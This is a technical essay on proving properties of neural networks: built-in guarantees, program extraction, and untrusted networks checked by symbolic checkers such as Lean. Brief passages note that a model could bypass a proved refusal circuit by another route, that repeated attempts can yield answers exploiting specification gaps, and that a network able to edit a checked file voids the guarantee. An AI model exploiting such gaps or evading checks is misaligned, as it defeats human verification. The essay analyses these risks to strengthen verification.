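A series of tests without failures likewise remains valid whatever is discovered about the weights, but it becomes irrelevant as soon as the inputs change. It is also worthless if the tests were not independent or the testers missed some of the failures. Even when the testing is done correctly, a network with a failure rate just above the bound will pass about one time in twenty.

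Somebody can overturn a heuristic explanation just by noticing that two parts of the calculation depend on the same input, as with $x_2$ in the logical formula, even if the network, its inputs and the specification stay the same. An engineer who relies on the explanation therefore needs to know who has looked for such connections and how thoroughly.

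## Networks whose design guarantees a property

The proofs, estimates and tests described so far all start from a trained network. A designer can sometimes prove a property before training, by restricting the network so that the property holds for any weights. The conclusion would then be false even if Premise 1 were entirely true of the trained network, because the proof doesn't depend on the weights that training produces.

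### An output that never falls

Suppose a bank wants a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. A function that never falls when any of its inputs rises is monotonic. The simplest way to build a monotonic network is to use ReLU units and allow no negative weights. The added constants $b$ can take any value.

The proof is short. Write $x \le x'$ if no number in $x$ is larger than its counterpart in $x'$. If the matrix $W$ has no negative entries, then

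$$x \le x' \;\Longrightarrow\; Wx+b \le Wx'+b \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b) \le \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx'+b).$$

Any number of layers preserves the order, by the same argument. Designers usually prevent negative weights by training an unrestricted number and using its square or absolute value as the weight.

This also makes some verification trivial. To find the largest output over a box of inputs, an engineer runs the network once with every input at its highest value, without searching through activity patterns.

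Another approach is to penalise the network during training whenever its output falls as an input rises. But *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) points out that such penalties usually apply only at training examples, so the property may fail on inputs unlike those.

The restriction on weights limits the network to convex functions. For a function of one input, convex means that the slope never decreases. Adding convex functions together with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying a ReLU to one. The valve network, $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$, has a weight of −1. Its output never falls as $x$ increases, but its slope goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so no network of the restricted design can compute the same function.

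*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that monotone ReLU networks can't compute the larger of two numbers, or even approximate it closely, although this function is convex. When the inputs to such a network rise, its slopes can rise but never fall. But the maximum's slope in the first input falls from 1 at (0.5, 0.2) to 0 at (0.6, 0.9), where both inputs are higher and the second is now the larger. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the maximum as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$.

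Later designs remove the limit. The valve function can also be written in these two ways:

$$f(x) \;=\; 1+\min(0,\;\max(0,x)-1) \;=\; \max(0,\;1-\max(0,\,1-x)).$$

The first version has only positive weights, but its second unit is a mirrored ReLU that keeps negative numbers unchanged and turns positive ones into zero. The second version uses ordinary ReLUs with weights of −1. Each layer reverses the order of its inputs, and the two reversals cancel. Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers of either design can approximate any monotonic function, although the layers may have to be very wide. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) had already shown that monotonic networks can need many more units than unrestricted ones.

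The bank would want the score to fall as debts rise, which it can arrange by reversing the sign of that input. It may want no restriction on other inputs, such as the applicant's age. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a design by Runje and Shankaranarayana that allows both. In the first layer, the designer chooses whether the score must rise with each input, must fall with it, or is unrestricted. The designer keeps the weights in all later layers non-negative.

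### A safe distance around every input

A different restriction limits how sensitive the network is. A function $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x',$$

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If one layer at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the two together multiply distances by at most six. A ReLU never increases a distance, so if no weight matrix stretches any vector, the whole network has $L = 1$.

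A designer can guarantee this property for every setting of the weights by calculating the matrix from a formula and letting training adjust the numbers that go into it. For example, a layer with two inputs could rotate its input by an angle $t$ chosen in training. A rotation preserves distances whatever $t$ is. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes similar formulas for large matrices and for the layers used on images.

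A known $L$ gives a theorem about each individual answer. Suppose the network's top score is ahead of the second by a gap $M$, and somebody changes the input by $\delta$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the resulting changes in the two scores. The Lipschitz condition gives $\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \le L\|\delta\|$. The gap shrinks by $b-a$, which is never more than $\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The other scores started further behind, so the answer can't change as long as

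$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With $L=1$ and a gap of 0.7, the answer is guaranteed not to change if the input moves by less than about 0.49. Computing this bound takes one run of the network and one division.

Ordinary ReLU networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value, and multiplying the layers' constants together usually gives an estimate too large to be useful. A large gap therefore doesn't show that an input is far from being misclassified. Brau and colleagues show an image on which an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with $L = 1$ had a guaranteed distance of 0.24 on the same image.

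The design guarantees that the formula is valid, but it does not guarantee large gaps, which training has to produce. As with local robustness in general, a safe distance is not evidence that the answer is correct.

The method works on networks far too large for verifiers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network with 2 billion weights on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This network has about 14 times as many weights as VGGNet16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The *LipNeXt* network classified 57.0% of test images correctly, and for 41.2% of all test images its answer was both correct and provably stable up to a distance of 36/255. So premise 2 fails for this property even at this scale.

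But the theorem applies to matrices that have exactly the required form, and approximations in the training method make the matrices drift slightly from it. Hu and colleagues correct the drift once per pass through the training data. They also train with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that the guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

Mistakes of this kind have affected real programs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a program that calculates safe distances and has a machine-checked proof of its correctness. During that work, its developers found that an earlier program could certify answers that weren't stable. A common cause of such errors is a standard method for estimating how much a matrix stretches vectors. The method approaches the true value from below, so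 stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the safe distance too large.

Chatbots can't use this design as it stands because the multiplications in their attention mechanism have no upper limit on their sensitivity to changes in the input. Researchers have replaced these multiplications with operations whose sensitivity is limited, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for image networks.

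### Symmetry

Some tasks have answers that shouldn't depend on the order or position of the data. A network can respect such a symmetry exactly if it processes every item with the same weights and then adds up the results:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \rho\bigl(\varphi(x_1)+\dots+\varphi(x_n)\bigr).$$

Swapping two items swaps two terms of a sum, so the output stays the same whatever functions $\varphi$ and $\rho$ the training produces. With a symmetric design, Gross and colleagues would not have had to allow for the worst order in their proofs about the largest of four numbers. (On a computer the order can still affect rounding.)

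To make any image classifier ignore quarter-turns, a designer can run it on all four rotations of the picture and average the scores. Turning the picture only changes the order of the rotations, so the average stays the same. This takes four runs instead of one. A built-in symmetry is useful only if the task has it too. This classifier, for example, can no longer distinguish a 6 from a 9 that is the same shape upside down.

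Image networks often slide one small set of weights across the picture, so that shifting the picture shifts the result. This symmetry is exact if the picture wraps around at its edges, but many networks surround the picture with zeros instead, which breaks the symmetry. Hu and colleagues found evidence that these zeros give a network information about position.

### Output layers that exclude forbidden answers

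Reluplex ran out of time trying to verify property 7 of the ACAS Xu networks, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. A designer could have guaranteed this property by adding a final step that discards the two strong turns in those situations and chooses among the other three options. The proof takes one line and holds for any network, though it doesn't show that the remaining advice keeps the aircraft apart.

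Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, developed a general version for networks that give several related answers at once. Suppose a network labels pictures and considers "dog" 70% likely and "animal" 40% likely. Taken separately, the likeliest answers are "dog" and "not an animal", which is absurd. The layer assigns probabilities to combinations of answers, sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest. If the two labels are treated as independent, the numbers are:

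| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and animal | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Dog, not animal | 0.42 | 0 |
| Not dog, animal | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The actual layer can also represent answers that depend on one another. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on labelling with categories and subcategories, finding paths and predicting preferences. It was more accurate than competing methods, and every output satisfied the constraints. By contrast, a training penalty such as the one in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) discourages violations but can't rule them out.

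A layer can list every combination of two labels, but thirty labels have about a billion combinations, so it needs a compact way to represent the permitted ones. Finding such a representation can't always be easy, because finding even one combination that satisfies an arbitrary set of logical rules is as hard as 3-SAT. *Casper* (2026) aims for a layer that guarantees any network's output satisfies the constraints, works at larger scale and needs no engineering beyond writing the constraints down. It is based on projection, which in general means replacing an invalid output with a nearby valid one.

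In all these designs, the proof covers only the last layer, so it holds even if the rest of the network is as disorganised as premise 1 claims. This also makes the guarantee narrow. For example, the last layer can ensure that a proposed route is an unbroken path on the map, but not that the map is accurate.

### Graph networks that are equivalent to rules

The designs above guarantee one property each, but for some graph neural networks, a restriction on the weights guarantees that the entire network is equivalent to a set of readable rules. These networks work on facts such as "Ann follows Bob" and "Bob is verified". Each person is a point in a graph, each "follows" fact is an arrow, and each label such as "verified" is a 1 or 0 attached to a point. In every layer, each point combines its own numbers with those of the points its arrows lead to. The network then compares the final numbers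 with a threshold to derive new labels.

The rules are in Datalog, a simple logical language in which every rule has the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, proved that a graph network has an equivalent Datalog program if it meets three conditions:

- the weights in its matrices are not negative
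- each point takes either the maximum or the sum of its neighbours' numbers
- its other functions are of a suitable monotonic kind, such as ReLU and a final threshold

Equivalent means that, for every possible collection of facts, the network derives exactly the same facts as one application of the rules.

Suppose a one-layer network adds 0.6 to a person's score for every verified account the person follows, and labels the person "trusted" if the score is at least 1. One such account isn't enough, but two are, so the rule is

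$$\text{Follows}(x,y) \wedge \text{Verified}(y) \wedge \text{Follows}(x,z) \wedge \text{Verified}(z) \wedge y \ne z \;\rightarrow\; \text{Trusted}(x).$$

To check this rule, an engineer can run the network on just the four facts in its condition, with different people as $y$ and $z$. If the network derives the label, it will also derive it from any larger collection containing such facts, because adding facts cannot lower the score. If the network had a negative weight, an added fact might lower the score below the threshold, and the rule would no longer hold.

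The hard part is showing that a finite list of rules is enough, since a person can follow any number of accounts and the sums can grow without limit. In the example, a third verified account makes no difference. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that every network of this kind has a similar cutoff, and that a terminating procedure can compute the whole program from the weights. They present this as a starting point for practical methods. Applying the rules once can't express, for example, that two people are connected by a chain of any length.

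The restrictions seem to reduce accuracy only a little on suitable tasks. Tena Cucala and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which such networks, using only the maximum, filled in missing facts about as well as other recent methods. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extended the approach to networks that predict links between points. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tested a similar restriction on networks in which each point averages its neighbours' numbers. Accuracy rose slightly on datasets that suit monotonic reasoning but fell substantially on one where an extra fact can cancel a conclusion.

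A rule that is sound for a network correctly describes what the network does, but what the network does may make no sense. Under one rule extracted from a monotonic network in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024), any sport that was part of an Olympic Games is the administrative area to which those Games belong. On one dataset, the 2025 work on averaging networks found an average of 29 rules with no conditions, so the network drew those conclusions about everything. Anyone who reads the rules can see such faults, which tests might have missed.

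### Training a network to be easier to verify

Unlike these designs, certified training guarantees no property in advance. For each training image, bound propagation gives an upper bound on the network's loss anywhere in a small region around the image, and training reduces that bound. The weights can still take any values, so a verifier has to check the finished network one image at a time.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared the leading methods and ran α,β-CROWN on the resulting networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The best methods use interval arithmetic, the crudest form of bound propagation, during training. The table compares some of their CIFAR-10 results with those of a Lipschitz network. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. "Certified" means the answer is correct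 and provably stays the same.

| Network | Permitted change | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaulen and colleagues, certified training | 2/255 in every value | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| Kaulen and colleagues, certified training | 8/255 in every value | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz design | distance of 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz design | distance of 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

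Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly, so a guarantee against changes of 8/255, which are hard for a person to see, lowers accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

The two halves of the table measure change differently. A distance of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness steps to one of an image's 3,072 values, or of less than one step to every value. Changing every value by 2/255 moves the image a distance of about 111/255, slightly beyond the limit in the last row. The Lipschitz network also benefited from extra, computer-generated training images.

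The certified-training figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they used separate images to choose the settings for CIFAR-10, every method did worse. They also found that progress has stalled for changes of 8/255, where the original interval method still does about as well as its successors.

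### Every guarantee must hold before training

A property that holds for every setting of the weights also holds for the random weights a network has before training, so considering an untrained network is a quick way to tell whether a design could guarantee it. An untrained network can be monotonic, insensitive to small changes, unaffected by the order of its inputs or limited to permitted outputs, but it can't recognise pedestrians or give good medical advice. Those abilities come from training, so no restriction on the weights alone can guarantee them. The certified percentages in the table have to be measured after training for the same reason.

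The properties that can be built in are also easy to pass from layer to layer, or to impose at the end. For example, two monotonic layers make a monotonic network. Nobody has defined what honesty would mean for a single layer, or shown that layers with that property would together give honest answers. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness on even a single image would require the system to have access to the right answer while it is running, and that no current approach comes close to certifying it.

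Goals of avoiding something are more promising, provided someone can list what to avoid or what to allow. A customer-service system that can only choose from 500 approved replies will never send any other, even if its weights are random. But nobody has a comparable list for open-ended conversation, where the same reply can be harmless to one person and harmful to another.

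## Turning a trained network into a readable program

Developers could let a network learn freely, rewrite what it has learnt as ordinary code, and then prove theorems about the code, instead of building a property into the network. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the fullest statement of this plan. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree with the argument against networks. They expect that powerful systems deployed with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily.

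### Learn with a network, run a program

Training works because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, so a computer can calculate which way to adjust every weight. Changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it, so a search through programs lacks this guidance. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks lose this advantage when training ends. The trained network is then only one way of carrying out a computation, and ordinary code running in parallel could be as fast. They conclude that replacing networks with verified code should not reduce performance.

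Tegmark and Omohundro's plan divides the work into four parts. Machine learning discovers the algorithm, people write the specification with help from AI, and AI systems write the code and the proof. A system might produce the code by describing its own methods, as a physicist who can catch a ball can also write down the laws of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI with human-level general intelligence could do this, by which point it may be too late. Alternatively, a separate AI could examine the network's weights and work out the algorithm. Either way, each program would come with a machine-checkable proof, and secure hardware would run only programs that have one.

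People have extracted rules from networks since the 1990s. Some looked for rules in the weights, while others fitted rules to a network's outputs on many inputs. Trepan, a program by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, built decision trees from such outputs. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. Rules with high fidelity are a good summary of a network, but high fidelity is not enough to prove a theorem about it.

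### A decision tree that imitates a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted decision trees in order to prove things about them. Their method, VIPER, starts with a network that has learnt a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. An exact translation of a network into a tree can be enormous, so VIPER trains a small tree to imitate the network:

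1. The network plays the game, and VIPER records each situation and the network's action.
2. VIPER trains a tree on these records.
3. The tree plays. For every situation it reaches, VIPER records what the network would have done.
4. VIPER adds these records to the old ones and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The third step is necessary because a tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network never gets into. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is expensive. Let $V(s)$ be the future score if the network plays on from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the future score if the next action is $a$ and the network then takes over. The weight is

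$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the cost of the worst possible action. In the video game Pong, any move is harmless while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before it arrives loses the point. With this weighting, a tree with 769 nodes played Pong perfectly, while a simpler imitation method needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes | Score of tree / network | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | 21 / 21 | Local robustness at five situations |
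| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 / 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Cart that balances a pole while moving | 3 | 200 / 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps, in a simplified model |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 / 4,189 | None |

The toy Pong theorem covers games of any length. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again, so the paddle never misses. A standard solver checked this in less than five seconds and found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in testing. Either adding one branch to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the fault, and in each case the solver proved that the tree never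 loses.

The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether it has others. The theorem covers only the tree. In another experiment, they wanted to prove that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree had this property, so they trained a new tree to imitate a conventional controller that did.

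The trees were much easier to verify than networks were at the time. Measuring the Pong tree's robustness took under three seconds in each of five situations. For a network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Verifiers have improved a great deal since. The Pong tree also had an easier task than the network it imitated, because it received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers, while the network played from the screen image. The theorems about the tree therefore do not cover the software that reads those numbers from the screen.

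A tree that a solver can check may still be unreadable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the rules behind a single VIPER decision, but that VIPER's deep trees are too large for a person to work through.

### From hidden states to Python

VIPER looks only at what the network does. MIPS, a method from Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, also looks inside. It works on small recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step of a sequence to the next:

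1. MIPS searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that computes the same function, and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It runs the network, collects the hidden states and groups them into clusters. It then labels each cluster with whole numbers or bits.
4. It tabulates which state and output follow from each state and input, looks for short formulas that fit the table, and puts them into a Python loop.

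For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, `a` and `b`. If `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted program updates the bits like this:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", so `a` is the next digit of the answer and `b` is the carry. This is the method children learn at school, applied to binary numbers.

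The simplification in step 2 can make the program much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has read, one version of the program contained lines such as `next_d = -b+e-x+472`. A simpler version just stored the five numbers and added them up.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write a program from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks had learnt perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures all occurred in extracting the program. In some cases noise blurred the clusters, and in others, such as finding the most common digit, the network used continuous quantities that do not form clusters. MIPS also failed to extract a program for finding the largest number seen so far, the same task as the loop with the two-case proof, even though the network for that task carries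 only one number from step to step.

*Weights to Code* (2026) tries to avoid the problem with continuous quantities by training a transformer designed for extraction, from which it generates Python.

Michaud and colleagues translated the binary adder into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and supplied the loop invariants by hand. Dafny then proved that the program correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. Like the toy Pong theorem, this result applies only to the program, since the network itself has only been tested.

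### Replacing the network or keeping it

If the extracted program replaces the network, a theorem about the program applies to the system that runs, but the program may perform worse than the network. VIPER's trees lost no performance on the simple games and about 4% on half-cheetah. The loss is larger for language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026), a language model wrote Python programs that imitate individual attention heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three models raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 16% in the best case. The remaining heads were still neural, so a theorem about the programs would not cover the whole model. So far, Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that code need not perform worse holds only for small tasks.

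If the network stays in use and the program only describes it, fidelity limits what the theorem is worth. Let $N$ be the network and $P$ the program, and suppose neither should ever give a forbidden output. For inputs drawn from some distribution,

$$\Pr[N \text{ gives a forbidden output}] \le \Pr[P \text{ gives one}] + \Pr[N \ne P].$$

A proof about $P$ makes the first term on the right zero. If the program and the network disagree on 1% of inputs, the network may give a forbidden output up to 1% of the time. So 99% agreement supports a claim about averages but not about every input. Even agreement on every test does not prove agreement on every input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) describes a short program for choosing closing quotation marks that matched all the examples used to select it. A solver then found a three-symbol input on which the program chose a double quote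 and the network's circuit chose a single one.

A claim about every input requires a proof that the network and the program agree, or that they differ by at most a known amount. If $|N(x)-P(x)| \le 0.1$ for every $x$ in a region and $P$ never exceeds 0.9 there, then $N$ never exceeds 1 in that region. The graph networks that are equivalent to Datalog rules come with such a proof, but most networks do not.

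The binary adder suggests how to prove that a network and its extracted program agree. An engineer could draw a small box around each of the four clusters and use bound propagation to check that, from anywhere in a box, each of the four possible pairs of digits leads to the box that the program predicts. If the network also starts in the right box and each box gives the right output, these 16 checks would prove by induction that the network and the program agree on numbers of any length. The extracted program supplies the invariant, but the proof is about the network itself, so nobody would have to replace the network with the program.

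### How much people have recovered from language models

The programs extracted from transformers are still small. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's own. Under a simplifying assumption, the translation can be exact, but the program is exponentially large. The researchers therefore remove everything that seems to make little difference, and count the result as faithful if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short programs for tasks such as copying a sequence or matching brackets, but only from networks that also worked on longer inputs than they were trained on. So premise 1 looks wrong for some trained networks and may be right for others that learnt the same kind of task less well.

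In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make extraction easier by training language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. The circuits that perform these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

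The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quote, another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies that sign to the end of the string. A different circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and found that long nested lists did make the model close only one bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The readable description led people to a class of failures without proving anything about the model's behaviour.

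Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

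In ordinary models, behaviour that looks simple can be spread across many components. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) looked for the components that make a model prefer the syntax of a particular programming language. For C# in CodeLlama-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, no small subset of the 40 candidate components reproduced 90% of their joint effect.

Somani found the same in a model the size of GPT-2. A small circuit for closing quotes was right on 511 of 512 new prompts, and one for closing brackets on 255 of 256. The only bracket circuit that made no mistakes on new prompts kept all 144 attention heads. Somani concluded that "we must build the object we can verify", and replaced an attention head in the quote circuit with a small symbolic program. A verifier then proved that the new circuit chooses correctly between two quote symbols on 1,280 listed prompts, few enough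 to run in full, and still does so after small changes to its final internal values. The proof covers only the modified model and the listed prompts, and the circuit chose wrongly on at least one input outside the list.

### Knowledge without a short program

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Some of what a language model has learned cannot be written as a short program. For example, no rule generates the capitals of the world's countries, so a program has to list them. As with the 100,000 logical rules, length matters less than whether a machine can check each entry separately. Checking entries separately seems unlikely to work for judgements that combine many weak clues, such as whether a remark is sarcastic, because each clue can change what the others mean.

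Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about training does not answer this objection, because it is only a reason to think that code could run as fast as a network. The code might still lack the structure a proof needs.

A better reply is that people only need to extract the part that matters for safety. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a large ordinary one on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. They have tried this on a small scale, using simple mappings between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type of mark.

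Extracting only the relevant part of a network would work if that part were separate from the rest, but it may not be. In Somani's model, before any modification, switching off the two attention heads in the quote circuit left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, because the network had another way to do the task. Similarly, even if an extracted circuit were proved to always refuse dangerous requests, the model might still comply by another route. A refusal circuit must also recognise a recipe for poison in any wording or language, so the part that matters for safety may include much of what the model knows about chemistry and language. The case for extraction is more convincing for a controller with a few numerical inputs, where a solver can check the whole extracted program, as it did for toy Pong.

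## Untrusted networks with a symbolic checker

Leroy verified the checker that inspects the results of one heuristic in CompCert, but not the heuristic itself. An engineer can treat a neural network the same way. The network proposes an answer, and a small program accepts or rejects it. The engineer doesn't have to extract a program from the network or calculate bounds for anything inside it.

Using a symbolic checker with an untrusted network works best when answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right, even if the factors came from a network that nobody understands.

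### A theorem that holds for any weights

Let $N_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$. For each problem $x$ it produces an answer $y$, and perhaps some evidence $w$, such as a proof. A checker $C$ reads all three, and it is sound if

$$C(x,y,w) = \text{accept} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Spec}(x,y),$$

where $\mathrm{Spec}(x,y)$ means that $y$ meets the specification for $x$. The system releases $y$ if the checker accepts it, and otherwise returns "no answer".

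The theorem is that, for every $\theta$ and every $x$, any answer the system releases meets the specification. The system releases $y$ only if $C$ accepts, and $C$ is sound, so $\mathrm{Spec}(x,y)$ holds. This proof does not use $\theta$, so the theorem holds even if premises 1 and 2 are both true of the network.

The proof assumes that every answer goes through the checker, and that the answer people use is the one the checker read. If a computer checks one copy of a file and then runs another that the network can still edit, the theorem doesn't apply.

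The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network will ever find an acceptable answer. With random weights it almost never would, and the system would be safe but useless. People have to measure the success rate. A low rate may be tolerable if each attempt takes little compute. For example, a network with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each independent attempt needs a thousand attempts on average.

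Repeated attempts are more of a problem when the specification has a gap. Suppose the network finds a real solution once in a thousand attempts, and an answer that exploits the gap once in a hundred. Both kinds pass the check, so about ten out of every eleven accepted answers exploit the gap.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

For mathematics, the checker already exists. Lean is a proof assistant like Isabelle and Coq, and the small part of it that decides whether a proof is valid is called its kernel (no relation to an operating system's kernel). Here is a complete Lean proof that "A and B" implies "B and A":

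```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the theorem and the second proves it. Lean treats a proof of "A and B" as a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof that one statement implies another is a function that turns any proof of the first into a proof of the second.

The kernel works out what the second line proves. Since `h` is a proof of "A and B", `h.2` proves B and `h.1` proves A, so the new pair proves "B and A". That matches the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the pair were in its original order, it would prove "A and B", and the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks longer proofs in the same way, using a fixed set of rules, whether a person or a network wrote them.

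Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a network with this kernel. The network suggests a step, Lean applies it and returns whatever remains to be proved, and the search continues until nothing remains. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) reports that AlphaProof learnt from millions of problems that another AI system had translated into Lean. Mistranslated problems did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still learn from correct proofs of them.

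At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate system for geometry, it earned a score equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof needed days of computation, far longer than contestants get, and people translated the competition problems into Lean by hand.

AI systems have since moved on to research problems. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results that it attributed to an internal version of its model Astra. People used the model to write up the arguments, and the model then formalised each one in Lean, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The start-up Axiom also pairs readable proofs with Lean versions. Its founding mathematician, Ken Ono, told Axios that Axiom's system had sometimes gone from an open problem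 to a machine-verified proof in about 24 hours (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026).

### Seven hundred manuscripts, fewer than half of them checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November.

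Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. A kernel would have rejected any formalized argument that depended on the wrong sign.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the more than half without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend, another mathematician, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That seems right, because readers have good reason to trust a formal proof even from a source that makes mistakes, but they have to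 check an informal one themselves. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant and only one that was formally verified.

Formalising a proof can take far more work than writing it for human readers. One of OpenAI's models had earlier settled a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, six times as many as the seL4 team's original proof. Most of that length came from a deep earlier theorem that nobody had yet formalised. OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids took less time to formalise than to find. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives 88 hours for finding the solution and 17 for formalising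 and verifying it.

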